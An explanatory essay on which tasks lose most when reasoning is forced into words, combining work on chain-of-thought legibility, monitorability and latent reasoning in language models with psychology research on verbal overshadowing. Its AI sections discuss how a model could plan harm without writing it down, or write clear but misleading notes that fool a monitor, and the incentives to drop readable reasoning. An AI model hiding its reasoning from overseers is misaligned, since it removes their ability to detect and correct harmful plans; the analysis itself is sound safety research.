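# Which tasks lose the most when reasoning is forced into words

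## What forcing reasoning into words means, and how to measure the loss

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, often write intermediate text, called a chain of thought (CoT), while working towards an answer. This makes them much better at mathematics, programming and planning. Developers and automated monitors also search the CoT for mistakes, deception and plans to cause harm.

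Written language may not suit every kind of thinking. Psychologists have found that describing something in words can impair later performance on tasks that rely on non-verbal knowledge of it, such as recognising a face. They call this verbal overshadowing. If reasoning in words makes models slower or less accurate on similar tasks, developers have a reason to let them reason in a form that nobody can read. The loss probably varies a lot from task to task, and it is easy to measure the wrong thing when estimating it.

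### How a model works through a problem

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and passes that list up through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier positions in the text and then does some further calculation on the result. After the top layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks one. That token joins the text, and the longer text becomes the input for the next round. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write the whole process as one function applied again and again. If $f$ takes a text and returns the next token, then

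$f^{0}(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^{k}(x) \cdot f(f^{k}(x))$

where the dot means "joined to".

A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do a huge number of calculations in parallel within a layer but only a limited number in sequence before it picks a token. Writing gets around this limit because each token the model produces goes back in at the bottom layer, and all the layers can then work on it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The person can still solve a long problem if the board holds whatever they will need for the next ten seconds.

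Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much written steps help a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Suppose the task is to follow five cups through a long series of swaps. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer that has to answer at once cannot do this for inputs of every length. Letting it write a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds little. If the number of steps is proportional to the length, it can follow the cups, and if the number is polynomial in the length, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. The proofs concern idealised models and inputs that grow without limit, so we can't use them to predict where a particular model will fail. But in the experiments in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), written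 steps also greatly raised accuracy on composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating logic circuits, especially in models with few layers.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the limit as the longest sequence of elementary operations a model can perform between one interpretable point and the next. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. If a model passed its hidden state from step to step instead of readable tokens, the bound would grow in proportion to the number of steps. Developers can also increase the amount of computation before each token, for example with looped transformers, which run the same layers several times.

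A model can therefore already think for a long time in text. Another medium would mainly change how much information each step can pass to the next.

### How much a token can carry

Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most $\log_2 100{,}000$ bits, or about 17, and only if every token is equally likely. A bigger vocabulary adds little. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) also gives about 17 bits for 150,000 tokens. The hidden state behind the token has 2,048 numbers at each position in one example design from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper. At 16 bits per number, a common precision, that is 32,768 bits, roughly 1,900 times what the token can carry. Many models have hidden states several times wider.

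It is tempting to treat that ratio as the price of thinking in words. But 32,768 bits is the size of the container, and nobody knows in general how much of it a model uses. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful formula for the capacity of $m$ hidden vectors:

$C = m \, d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B$

Here $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of coordinates that can effectively carry information, and $B$ is the number of distinguishable values each can take. Five coordinates with sixteen distinguishable values each would give 20 bits, more than a token can carry. The usable amount depends on how well one part of the system encodes information and how well another part reads it.

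The ratio has a more basic problem. The model computes its hidden state from the text and, as Levy and colleagues point out, could rebuild from the tokens anything that persists from one round to the next. The narrow channel therefore discards computation but no information about the problem. Even some of that computation remains available, because the software stores earlier hidden states and later tokens can consult them. However, *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that only layers above the one that produced a stored state can read it. A result that first appears at layer 20 cannot return to layer 1 for more processing unless the model writes it down, so the model must use tokens on it or work it out again.

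For many tasks, forcing reasoning into words hardly matters because the next step needs very little information. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, where each term depends on all the earlier ones. Getting from 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to 42 takes a fair amount of multiplying and adding, but only those five small numbers need to be kept. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* puts the theoretical minimum memory for its benchmark at 110 to 281 bits, which would fit in 7 to 17 tokens. In practice, writing one plain line per item took about twenty tokens for each item, so text written this way carries much less information per token than it could.

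A model can make up for this loss by writing more. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) shows, under its own assumptions, that the gap between an ideal continuous step and the best step available in tokens vanishes as the text gets longer. If that holds for real models, much of the loss would appear as longer answers and waits, and less of it as wrong answers.

Some tasks seem harder to reason through in text. For example, a problem might depend on the exact layout of a 100-by-100 grid of black and white squares with no pattern. The layout contains 10,000 bits, so writing it out would take at least 600 tokens even if each token carried as much information as theoretically possible, and the model might have to rewrite much of it after every change. Choosing a token also commits the model to one option. In *Lapras* (2026), which concerns models that reason about time series, a hidden-state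 step can keep several candidate tokens at once. Text can list the candidates too, but this makes it longer.

An alternative medium for reasoning doesn't always need to carry more information per symbol than ordinary tokens can. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) trained a small model to reason in its own code. Accuracy on four grade-school benchmarks rose as the code grew from 2,500 symbols to 10,000, the size the paper settled on. Each symbol in a code that size can carry at most about 13 bits, which is less than the maximum for an ordinary token.

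### Legibility and monitorability

Legibility is how well a human or a weaker model can read and follow a chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades it from 0, for gibberish or text in a different language from the question, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. The paper separately grades coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Five models from 2025 scored 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum for legibility, and 95% to 99% for coverage, on hard questions they had answered correctly.

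In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) instead give part of a chain of thought to a weaker model and check whether that model can finish the problem. The two methods can give different results. A terse proof might get full marks from a strong grader but be useless to a weak model that cannot fill in the missing steps.

Monitorability is a broader concept. It is how well an overseer can use the available evidence to tell what a model is doing and whether it will cause harm. Here that evidence is mainly the chain of thought, but the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also includes actions and outputs.

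Reasoning can be legible and still be hard to monitor. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that calculates Catalan numbers but adds ten to each one it writes down, so its notes read 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. A reader who takes these clearly written numbers at face value will be wrong about all of them. Clear text can also leave out what matters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks on which a model needs to write its reasoning down from tasks on which it only tends to. On the second kind, a model might plan something harmful without writing the plan down.

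### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

When people say that "reasoning in text" helps or hurts a model, they may be comparing written reasoning with none, readable text with unreadable text, or text with another medium.

Tests that forbid written working compare written reasoning with none, as do the proofs about serial computation. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, reported one such test by AISI. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested earlier reached only about 6 minutes. Researchers call this figure a no-CoT time horizon. It gives a good idea of how much a model can do without written reasoning, but it cannot show whether words are better for recording intermediate steps than diagrams or hidden states would be.

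Comparing readable with unreadable text keeps the medium the same, because both models write tokens but people can follow only one model's. The best evidence comes from pairs of training runs that differ only in a legibility reward, a training signal for keeping reasoning readable. Correlations across different models are much weaker evidence. Roytburg and colleagues studied 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models and found that more accurate models tended to write text that was slightly less useful to weaker ones, with a correlation of −0.39. But the 12 models also differ in size, data and training method, and Kimi-K2-Thinking, among the most accurate, ranked first for usefulness. The correlation therefore doesn't show that making a given model write more clearly would make it less accurate.

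*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) helps distinguish garbled text from a change in the medium a model reasons in. Its version of the depth measure stays the same when ordinary training makes a chain of thought illegible, as long as the model still reasons through the tokens it learned from human-made data. The measure can rise sharply when a new design passes hidden states between steps.

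To compare reasoning in text with reasoning in another medium, researchers need closely matched models that attempt the same problems in each. Wang and colleagues come close with a model that feeds its previous hidden state back in alongside each new token. They can switch this feedback off without changing the model's weights. In the version trained with the most compute, turning the feedback on raised accuracy from 68.1% to 70.7% on GSM8K (school word problems) and from 45.4% to 49.0% on MATH-500 (competition problems). Scores on two programming tests improved by about one point each.

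Any harm the training did to the model's text-only mode, which may have made the alternative look better, was small. An ordinary transformer trained on the same number of tokens scored 68.4% and 46.4% on the two mathematics tests. Differences of a point or so deserve little weight, because the models had only a billion parameters and the MATH-500 score fell from 46.0% to 45.4% in a version with less feedback training.

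### Verbalisation cost and pressure

The quantity of interest is the verbalisation cost. For a task domain $d$,

$C(d) = A_{\text{free}}(d) - A_{\text{read}}(d)$

$A_{\text{read}}$ is the performance a model reaches with readable reasoning. $A_{\text{free}}$ is the best performance it can reach without readable reasoning, whether by answering at once, writing private shorthand, drawing pictures, passing hidden states along or any other route. The loss is positive where one of these routes beats words and negative where words are best. A fair estimate keeps model size and training compute about equal on both sides.

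Researchers can't observe $A_{\text{free}}$ directly, because they can test only the methods they have. Testing one alternative gives a lower bound on it, which may rise as methods improve. For example, if a model does better answering immediately than writing out its reasoning, the verbalisation cost is at least as large as the difference. If writing helps, we can't conclude anything about the cost, because some untested medium might help more.

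In an invented example, a model solves 20% of a set of spatial puzzles when it answers at once, 60% with readable reasoning and 75% when it can work with images. Readable reasoning adds 40 points, but restricting the model to words still loses 15. A developer who wants those 15 points has to use something other than text, even though writing helps a lot on these puzzles.

Accuracy is only part of the incentive. Pressure, the overall incentive to drop readable reasoning in a domain, also includes savings:

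$P(d) = v(d)\,C(d) + S_{\text{tokens}}(d) + S_{\text{delay}}(d)$

Here $v$ is the value to the developer of one more percentage point of accuracy, and the two $S$ terms are the savings from generating fewer tokens and from answering sooner, all in the same units. Suppose that, per thousand puzzles, a point is worth $2 and switching from text to another medium saves $10 in tokens and $5 in delay. A 15-point loss from using text then produces a pressure of $45. With no accuracy gain from switching, the pressure would still be $15, and if the other medium were five points worse, the developer would still gain $5 by switching.

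Wang and colleagues found that hidden-state feedback often shortened their model's written reasoning, although the effect was weaker after they trained the model to follow instructions. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a similar saving as a commercial attraction of looped transformers, which can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

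## Human evidence on faces, tastes and spatial judgement

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler first reported verbal overshadowing in 1990, in experiments on eyewitness memory. In the best-known one, volunteers watched a short video of a bank robbery and then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task. Half then wrote a detailed description of the robber's face, while the others listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then saw a line-up of eight photographs, including one of the robber, and either picked someone or said the robber was not there. Those who had described the face picked the robber 25 percentage points less often than those who had not.

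This was surprising because going over something in words usually helps people remember it. But the experiment measures how describing a face affects a judgement that people then make by other means. The describers could still consult their visual memory of the face, and nobody had to choose a photograph by reasoning aloud. The experiment therefore doesn't directly measure how much worse people do when they have only words to work with.

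### Replicating the face experiment

The original samples were small. In another of the 1990 experiments, people described the robber straight after the video and waited ten minutes before the line-up. The drop in accuracy was 22 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval was from less than 1 point to 44.

Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the work in 31 laboratories, which registered their plans in advance and used the original video and line-up. Participants spent five minutes writing either a description of the robber or a list of countries and capitals, and 20 minutes on a crossword. The shared instructions mistakenly put the writing before the crossword, whereas the best-known 1990 experiment had put it after. A participating laboratory noticed the error before anyone had analysed the data, and 22 of the teams then reran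 the experiment in the intended order.

| When people described the robber | Laboratories | Drop in correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video, 20 minutes before the line-up | 31 | 4.0 points | 0.9 to 7.2 |
| 20 minutes after the video, just before the line-up | 22 | 16.3 points | 12.1 to 20.5 |

When the description came just before the line-up, all 22 laboratories found a drop, ranging from about 11 to 29 points. When it came early, no single laboratory's result ruled out zero, and the effect appeared only when the team pooled the results. Counting each laboratory as a success or a failure would have missed it.

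Swapping the tasks changed both the wait between seeing the face and describing it and the wait between describing it and seeing the line-up, so the replication doesn't show which one mattered. Older experiments suggest it was the wait before the line-up. In their review *Why do words hurt?*, Chin and Schooler (2008) report that Finger and Pezdek weakened the effect by adding a delay before the line-up, and that Finger later got a similar recovery by having people listen to music or work on a maze. If that is right, the after-effect of describing is short-lived and matters most when the judgement follows at once. It would then be less of a worry for the police, since witnesses seldom see a line-up right after giving a description, than for anyone who thinks aloud and then answers immediately.

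Before the replication, the best estimate came from Meissner and Brigham, who in 2001 combined 29 comparisons covering 2,018 people. They found an average correlation of about 0.12 between describing a face and failing to identify it. If roughly half of witnesses identify the face correctly, those who describe it first do worse by about 12 percentage points, which lies between the two replication results. Some of the combined studies found no effect or a benefit. Alogna and colleagues note that the published studies contained more significant results than such small samples should have produced, so the 12 points may be too high.

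Meissner, Sporer and Susa (2008) used 33 papers, with 4,278 participants, to examine whether people who describe a face well also recognise it well. They found a small but reliable relationship. This does not show that writing a good description helps, because a person with a clear memory of a face might do better at both. However, Chin and Schooler cite experiments by Brown and Lloyd-Jones in which describing faces made people better at telling them apart under certain conditions. One would expect this benefit when the faces differ in ways that are easy to name, such as when only one man in a line-up has a beard.

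### Wine, and the gap between palate and vocabulary

If describing a perception does harm because words fit it poorly, the harm should depend on the person as well as the task. Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, tested this on 107 adults grouped by their experience with red wine. The 39 novices drank it less than once a month. The 43 intermediates drank it about seven times a month but had little or no formal training. The 25 experts worked in the wine trade or had taken several courses.

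Each person tasted a red wine from an opaque cup and spent four minutes either describing it or solving a crossword. They then tasted four wines, including the original, and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each was the original. The score was the rating for the right wine minus the average rating for the other three, so 6 was perfect and 0 meant the person's ratings did not distinguish the right wine from the others.

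Describing the wine clearly hurt only the intermediates. Without describing, they recognised wines about as well as the experts. But on a four-point quiz about wine terms and facts, they averaged 1.9, much closer to the novices' 1.1 than to the experts' 3.8, so they could taste differences they had no words for. The novices, who had little perceptual skill to lose, did somewhat better after describing, though the improvement just missed statistical significance. Many of them wrote at length about one or two obvious qualities such as bitterness, which may have been enough to identify the right wine.

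Describing also seems to have changed what people relied on. Among those who did the crossword, the best predictor of recognition was how often they drank red wine (a correlation of 0.40), while among the describers it was their quiz score (0.39).

Fallshore and Schooler found that describing a face impaired recognition when the face was of the viewer's own race, but not when it was of another race. People usually have more perceptual practice with faces of their own race. When a separate group tried to pick out the faces from the written descriptions, they did slightly better with the descriptions of other-race faces, so the descriptions did not reflect the viewers' extra skill with own-race faces.

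People choose whether to become wine experts, so experts may differ from other drinkers in other ways. Melcher and Schooler therefore trained people to recognise mushrooms in a later experiment, summarised by Chin and Schooler. One group practised telling mushrooms apart by eye, and another learned concepts for classifying them. Describing a mushroom then made the first group worse at recognising it and the second group better. This is better evidence that a mismatch between skill and vocabulary causes the harm.

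The wine result is fragile. When Melcher and Schooler's participants repeated the whole task with a second set of wines, the harm to the intermediates disappeared. Their descriptions had not improved much, so the intermediates had probably changed how they used them. The study also had only 25 experts across both conditions, too few to rule out a moderate effect on them. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported a replication attempt in which Angus Hughson and Robert Boakes tested 20 novices and 20 regular drinkers who were not experts. Describing a wine instead seemed to help people distinguish it from others.

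It is also unclear whether experts' vocabulary helps their memory much. *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* (2016) compared 24 experts with 24 novices. The experts were better at remembering wines and naming smells, but those who were good at naming smells were not especially good at remembering them. Experts' vocabulary may develop alongside their tasting ability without improving it.

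### Distances on a map

Spatial memory allows a sharper test because only some spatial knowledge is easy to put into words. A route is easy to describe ("left at the church, then on past the school"), but the straight-line distance between every pair of buildings in town is much harder to write down.

In *How Did You Get Here from There?*, Fiore and Schooler (2002) had 81 students spend 12 minutes learning a map of a small town with a marked route past 16 landmarks. Half the students then wrote down everything they remembered about the route, while the rest wrote about a time their memory had failed them. All the students then estimated distances between pairs of landmarks, both along the route and in a straight line. Fiore and Schooler picked the pairs so that one kind of distance barely predicted the other.

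Each student's score was the correlation between estimated and true distances. For straight-line distances, the average was 0.52 in the control group and 0.41 among students who had described the route. The same students also estimated distances along the route from the same map, and describing it barely affected those scores, which averaged 0.79 in the control group and 0.78 among those who had described it.

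That makes it hard to blame tiredness or distraction. But the instructions asked people to write about the route, so other kinds of description may not have the same effect. Someone told to write "the school is far to the north-east of the church" might have kept more of the layout in mind. Fiore and Schooler also used only one measure of layout knowledge.

Verbal skill protected people less than the wine study would suggest. After describing a route, only students with small vocabularies got worse at judging distances along it, but both they and students with large vocabularies got worse at judging straight-line distances. Perhaps a large general vocabulary doesn't supply the words needed to record a layout precisely.

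The map effect may also be smaller than it first looked. In *Turning the Lens* (2014), a commentary on the face replication, Schooler recalls that effects on memory for maps and music were easier to obtain in the first experiments than in later ones. One would expect this if the early studies were small and partly lucky, though Schooler suspects that something else may also be involved.

### Tilting imaginary glasses

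If two glasses of the same height are filled to the same level and tilted together, the wider one spills first. Many people get this wrong when asked outright, but they often get it right when they close their eyes, imagine holding each glass, and tilt their hands until the water would reach the rim. Schwartz and Black (1999) studied this contrast in five experiments in *Inferences through imagined actions*. Their participants tilted a glass of imagined molasses further than one with the same amount of imagined water, which suggests that they were simulating how the liquid moves.

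Frick, Daum and colleagues (2009) built on the task in *Effects of action on children's and adults' mental imagery*, asking adults and children aged five, seven and nine to tilt empty glasses until imaginary water would reach the rim. Kubricht, in *Reasoning About the Dynamics of Substances*, also extended the original question to liquids that differ in volume and thickness. Computer models that simulate a liquid's flow from imprecise information can reproduce people's answers to such problems, while models that only learn statistical patterns from examples do not.

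The comparison is between answering a question outright and acting the answer out in imagination. Nobody has to describe anything, so this is not strictly verbal overshadowing. People who answer outright may be using a crude mental picture or a quick guess, without any words.

The problem also has a simple solution on paper. The water surface stays level as the glass tilts, so the water climbs one side. If the gap between water and rim is $g$ and the glass has radius $r$, an upright cylinder that is at least half full spills at the angle $\theta$ where

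$\tan \theta = \dfrac{g}{r}$

When the water is 3 cm below the rim, a glass of radius 3 cm spills at 45 degrees and one of radius 5 cm at about 31. Anyone who knows a little trigonometry can work this out in writing, and will be more exact than someone tilting their hands. People can fail at the glasses task in words because most of them don't think of this method, whereas they can fail with faces because ordinary vocabulary doesn't record what they know. More skill or education could remove the loss on the glasses but might do little for faces.

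### Three explanations

Chin and Schooler set out three accounts of verbal overshadowing, which make different predictions about the tasks that should suffer.

| Explanation | Where describing should do harm | Where it should do none |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement: people rely on their own faulty description instead of the original memory | Things that are hard to describe, and more so the worse the description | Things that nobody described |
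| Processing shift: describing draws attention from the whole to the parts | Judgements about overall arrangement, even of things nobody described, for a short time | Judgements that depend on separate features or on a sequence |
| Caution: describing makes people less willing to commit themselves | Tasks with a "none of these" option | Forced choices and numerical estimates |

Replacement fits the wine and mushroom results well, because people who can perceive more than they can put into words will write poor descriptions. It also fits an experiment in which Meissner and colleagues made people fill 25 lines with details of a face, guessing if necessary. The harm was greatest there, presumably because some of the guesses were wrong.

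But the description is very unlikely to have literally replaced the visual memory. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino (1997), in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, cite one of the 1990 experiments, in which giving people less time to recognise a face reduced the harm. If the description had overwritten the visual memory, hurrying people could not have restored it. It seems more likely that the visual memory comes to mind first and the verbal one then competes with it.

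The idea that a faulty description replaces the original memory also has trouble explaining why describing one thing can impair memory for another. Chin and Schooler review experiments in which describing one face made people worse at recognising another face they had seen but not described. In others, people saw 13 faces and described only the last, and they became worse at recognising the first 12 too. In one experiment, describing a car impaired memory for a face, even though a faulty description of a car contains no false information about a face.

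Caution explains some of the line-up results. Clare and Lewandowsky found that when the culprit was missing from the line-up, people who had written a description did better, because they were more willing to pick nobody. When the researchers removed that option, describing the culprit no longer did harm. The large replication also fits this explanation. People who failed to identify the robber had either picked an innocent man or said the robber was not there. Among them, the share who had picked an innocent man was 11.5 percentage points lower for early describers than for their controls, and 15.5 points lower for late describers than for theirs.

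The face experiment is by far the best replicated of these, but part of the loss it found may reflect reluctance to answer rather than a loss of knowledge. Every line-up in the replication included the robber, so Alogna and colleagues could not check whether people who had described him would have been better at clearing the innocent.

Still, caution can't fully explain the harm. The pattern of errors shifted by fairly similar amounts at the two timings, but the loss of accuracy was about four times larger when the description came just before the line-up. Other researchers have found harm in forced choices, where participants can't decline to choose. Brown and Lloyd-Jones measured caution separately from the ability to tell faces apart, and found the harm in that ability. The wine score compares one rating with three others, so lowering all four ratings equally would leave it unchanged.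 The map task doesn't include a choice that participants could decline to make.

The idea of a processing shift, which Schooler set out in *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift* (2002), covers the widest range of findings. People recognise a familiar type of face largely by how its parts fit together, but they describe it part by part, mentioning a thin nose or dark eyebrows. If the habit of looking at parts lingers into the line-up, it will interfere with recognising any face, described or not, and will wear off with time or after listening to some music. The map results follow the same division, since a route is a sequence of parts and a layout is not. Fallshore and Schooler's finding that describing a face did no harm when the test photographs were upside down also fits, because people mostly recognise upside-down faces by their separate features.

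Macrae and Lewis found a similar effect when people focused on details without describing anything. They showed people the robbery video and then large letters made up of small ones, such as a big S built from little Js. Those who had to keep reading out the small letters were afterwards worse at identifying the robber than a control group, and those who read out the large letters were better.

The account does not easily explain why people who name pictures while first looking at them are later worse at rotating them mentally. These people are thinking verbally from the start, so no later shift is needed. Chin and Schooler also remark that surprisingly few researchers had tried to measure the supposed shift directly, for example by showing people who have just described a face a large letter made of small ones and checking whether they notice the small letters first. They expect different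 mechanisms to operate in different situations.

That seems the most reasonable reading, and it narrows down the tasks at risk. The judgements most likely to suffer are those that depend on the way many parts fit together, made by someone who can perceive more than they can describe, soon after putting what they perceived into words. Tasks that depend on a few nameable features or a sequence of steps should suffer little, and describing may even help. The processing account also predicts worse performance on insight problems as well as perceptual tasks, because insight problems require people to give up their first way of seeing the problem.

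## Human evidence on insight problems, hidden rules and exceptions

People usually solve an insight problem by suddenly seeing it differently, after getting stuck on the obvious approach. In *Thoughts Beyond Words* (1993), Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks tested whether putting thoughts into words makes this shift less likely. Some participants had to talk while they worked on the problem, and this is closer to reasoning in text than describing a face before a line-up is.

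### How an insight problem works

One of their problems concerns a prisoner who wants to escape from a tower with a rope half as long as the drop. The prisoner divides the rope in half, ties the two parts together and reaches the ground. The solver has to explain how.

Suppose the drop is 20 metres and the rope is 10. Most people picture cutting across the rope, which gives two 5-metre pieces that still total 10 metres when the prisoner ties them together. More cuts don't add length, and more careful arithmetic doesn't help. The answer is to unravel the rope lengthwise. Each half is thinner but still 10 metres long, so tied together they reach the ground, if we ignore the length used by the knot.

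To solve this, people have to think of the rope as a bundle of strands instead of a line. Everyone knows that ropes have strands, but it is hard to remember this when nothing in the obvious approach brings it to mind. On Ohlsson's account, activation builds up on such a memory outside awareness until it is strong enough to notice. People can report the memory but not the search that retrieved it. Someone who has to keep talking will probably talk about the lengths of the pieces, which may reinforce the wrong picture and make the weaker association harder to notice. Durkin observed in 1937 that people thinking aloud tended to go quiet just before a sudden solution. In the 1993 experiments, the experimenter prompted people who were thinking aloud to continue after 15 seconds of silence.

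In one problem from the non-insight set, by contrast, four suspects make statements, and only one statement is true. A denies the crime, B calls A a liar, C calls B a liar, and D accuses B. B and C contradict each other, so one of them must be telling the truth. A and D are therefore both lying, which means A did it. Each step is easy to say aloud and leads to the next.

### What the 1993 experiments found

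In their third experiment, Schooler and colleagues gave 40 students three insight problems and three step-by-step problems of similar difficulty, with six minutes for each. Half worked silently, and the other half had to say whatever crossed their minds, without planning it or trying to make it sound good. Talking lowered the share of insight problems solved by about 25 percentage points and the share of step-by-step problems by about 5. When the team repeated this with new students, the drops were 35 points for insight problems and less than 2 for step-by-step problems. With about 20 people in each group trying three insight problems, a 35-point drop is roughly 21 fewer solutions in 60 attempts.

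In the first two experiments, students worked on an insight problem for two minutes, then stopped for 90 seconds and either wrote down how they had been trying to solve it or did a crossword. In the first experiment, the writers solved 35.6% of the problems and the crossword group solved 45.8%. In the second, the figures were 37.3% and 47.5%.

The crossword doesn't explain the gap, although a break from a problem can help. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) pooled many studies and found that breaks helped on average. But in the second experiment, a group that worked without a break solved 51.2%.

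Oddly, though, the writers in the first experiment were already solving fewer problems than the crossword group before anyone stopped to write. The gap was 6.4 points then and grew by only 3.8 points afterwards. All the students knew in advance what the interruption would involve, so the writers may have been rehearsing their reports from the start. The groups may also have differed by chance, as neither the early gap nor the later increase was statistically significant on its own.

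In the fourth experiment, some students got a hint that they might be stuck in the wrong way of seeing a problem and should try another. Among students who got the hint, talkers still had a solution rate 22 points lower than silent students on insight problems. Their rate was also 29 points lower on step-by-step problems, where there was almost no gap without the hint. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the hint made people search their memories for a trick even when there wasn't one. If so, the harm from talking depends on how someone approaches a problem as well as on the problem itself. But the researchers had not predicted the gap on step-by-step problems, so it needs a separate test.

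### Insight problems or spatial problems?

Psychologists disagree about what these results mean. On the "special process" view, insight depends on unconscious processes that people cannot report, so talking should interfere with it. On the "business as usual" view, people escape a dead end by the same deliberate steps they use on other problems, such as noticing that an approach has failed and checking their assumptions, so talking should do no particular harm to insight.

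The 1993 experiments by Schooler and colleagues can't separate the effect of talking on insight from its effect on spatial reasoning. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010), in *Verbalization and problem solving*, point out that at least two of the three insight problems in the think-aloud experiments were largely spatial, while the comparison problems were mostly verbal. Schooler and colleagues had also chosen the three insight problems that showed the largest effects in their first two experiments, so the results may not carry over to other insight problems.

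Gilhooly and colleagues therefore gave 80 students 32 problems, eight of each combination of insight or non-insight and spatial or verbal. The students had four minutes for each, and half of them thought aloud. These average solution rates leave out problems that nearly everyone or nearly nobody solved:

| Type of problem | Silent | Thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal insight | 65% | 64% |
| Spatial insight | 49% | 42% |
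| Verbal non-insight | 54% | 61% |
| Spatial non-insight | 41% | 35% |

Talking lowered scores on spatial problems by 6 or 7 points, whether or not the problems needed insight, and slightly raised scores on verbal problems overall. This fits the map experiments, in which describing a route harmed judgements about layout. The loss on spatial problems was much smaller than the loss found in 1993.

Two verbal insight problems did show large drops when people talked while solving them. In one, lilies on a lake double every day and cover it on day 60, and the solver has to work out when the lake was half covered (day 59). The solution rate was 70% in silence and 48% with talking. On a problem about drawing matching socks from a drawer, it was 80% in silence and 60% with talking. But with 32 problems, one or two such results could easily arise by chance. Fleck and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of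 Verbal Protocols in the Study of Insight*, found no drop on either problem, or on a coin puzzle from the 1993 set, and the talkers who solved the lily problem were quicker than the silent solvers. However, they had only 22 silent participants, so they could have missed a gap of 20 points on any one problem.

Time limits may explain some of the disagreement. In *When Distraction Helps*, Ball, Marsh and colleagues (2015) gave 96 people three spatial insight problems, with seven and a half minutes for each. Halfway through, people thinking aloud had solved clearly fewer than people working in silence. By the end they had caught up, solving 56% against the silent group's 53%. With a shorter time limit, the delay would have looked like a loss of accuracy. However, the team analysed the halfway point after seeing the shape of the results. They also treated each person's three attempts as independent,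 which makes the results seem more certain than they are.

Two other groups in the same experiment did better than the silent one. One repeatedly counted from 1 to 7 while working, and the other listened to a recording of the same numbers. Ball and colleagues argue that these distractions blocked the inner speech that people normally use when they work silently. If they are right, comparing people who talk aloud with people who work silently may understate how much words interfere with solving these problems, because the silent group is using words too.

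Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025) report the largest recent effect in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*. They gave 120 students one problem each and ten minutes to solve it. The insight problem was to make a deer drawn with five lines face another way by moving one line. 57% of students who worked silently solved it, compared with 13% of those who talked while working. On a puzzle that required replacing letters with digits to make a correct sum, talking raised the solution rate from 30% to 80%.

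The results are striking, and the talkers did poorly even with extra time. But the study used only one problem of each kind, and the insight problem was again the spatial one. Macchi and colleagues also told the talkers to explain their procedure, which is different from asking them to think aloud.

### What the Bayes factors can settle

A statistically nonsignificant result may mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too imprecise to detect one. A Bayes factor helps tell these apart. It is the probability of the data if a specified effect exists, divided by their probability if it does not. Researchers often treat a value of at least 3 as evidence for the effect, a value of at most a third as evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

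Kiyokawa and Dienes (2019), in *Getting Insight by Talking to Others*, calculated a Bayes factor for Gilhooly and colleagues' finding that talking did not harm insight problems significantly more than other problems. The extra harm in the 1993 study was about 20 points in six minutes, so they expected about 13 points in four minutes. The observed figure was 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, which gave a Bayes factor of 0.92, almost no evidence either way. But the same numbers give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 10 points, so a modest extra harm to insight is possible, while one of 20 points looks unlikely, at least on this broader set of problems.

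Kiyokawa and Dienes (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, reanalysed earlier studies in the same way and concluded that some had been wrong to report no effect. They published only a short abstract, without a combined estimate of the effect or a list of the studies. Their reanalysis is a good reason not to count every failed replication as evidence against the effect, but it doesn't establish that talking harms insight in general, or by how much.

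The experiments provide stronger evidence that putting reasoning into words impairs performance on spatial puzzles than that it impairs insight itself. The two effects are hard to separate because many classic insight problems involve moving coins, matches or lines.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

Ericsson and Simon, who developed the standard method for recording people's thoughts, distinguished several things a person might do when asked to talk. Someone adding numbers may already be thinking in words and can say them aloud. Someone rotating a shape in their head has to translate the thought into words first, which takes time but, according to Ericsson and Simon, shouldn't change the course of the thinking. Someone asked to give reasons has to come up with information they might never have considered, which changes their thinking. Ericsson (2002) interprets verbal overshadowing similarly,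 as a result of telling people what to put into words.

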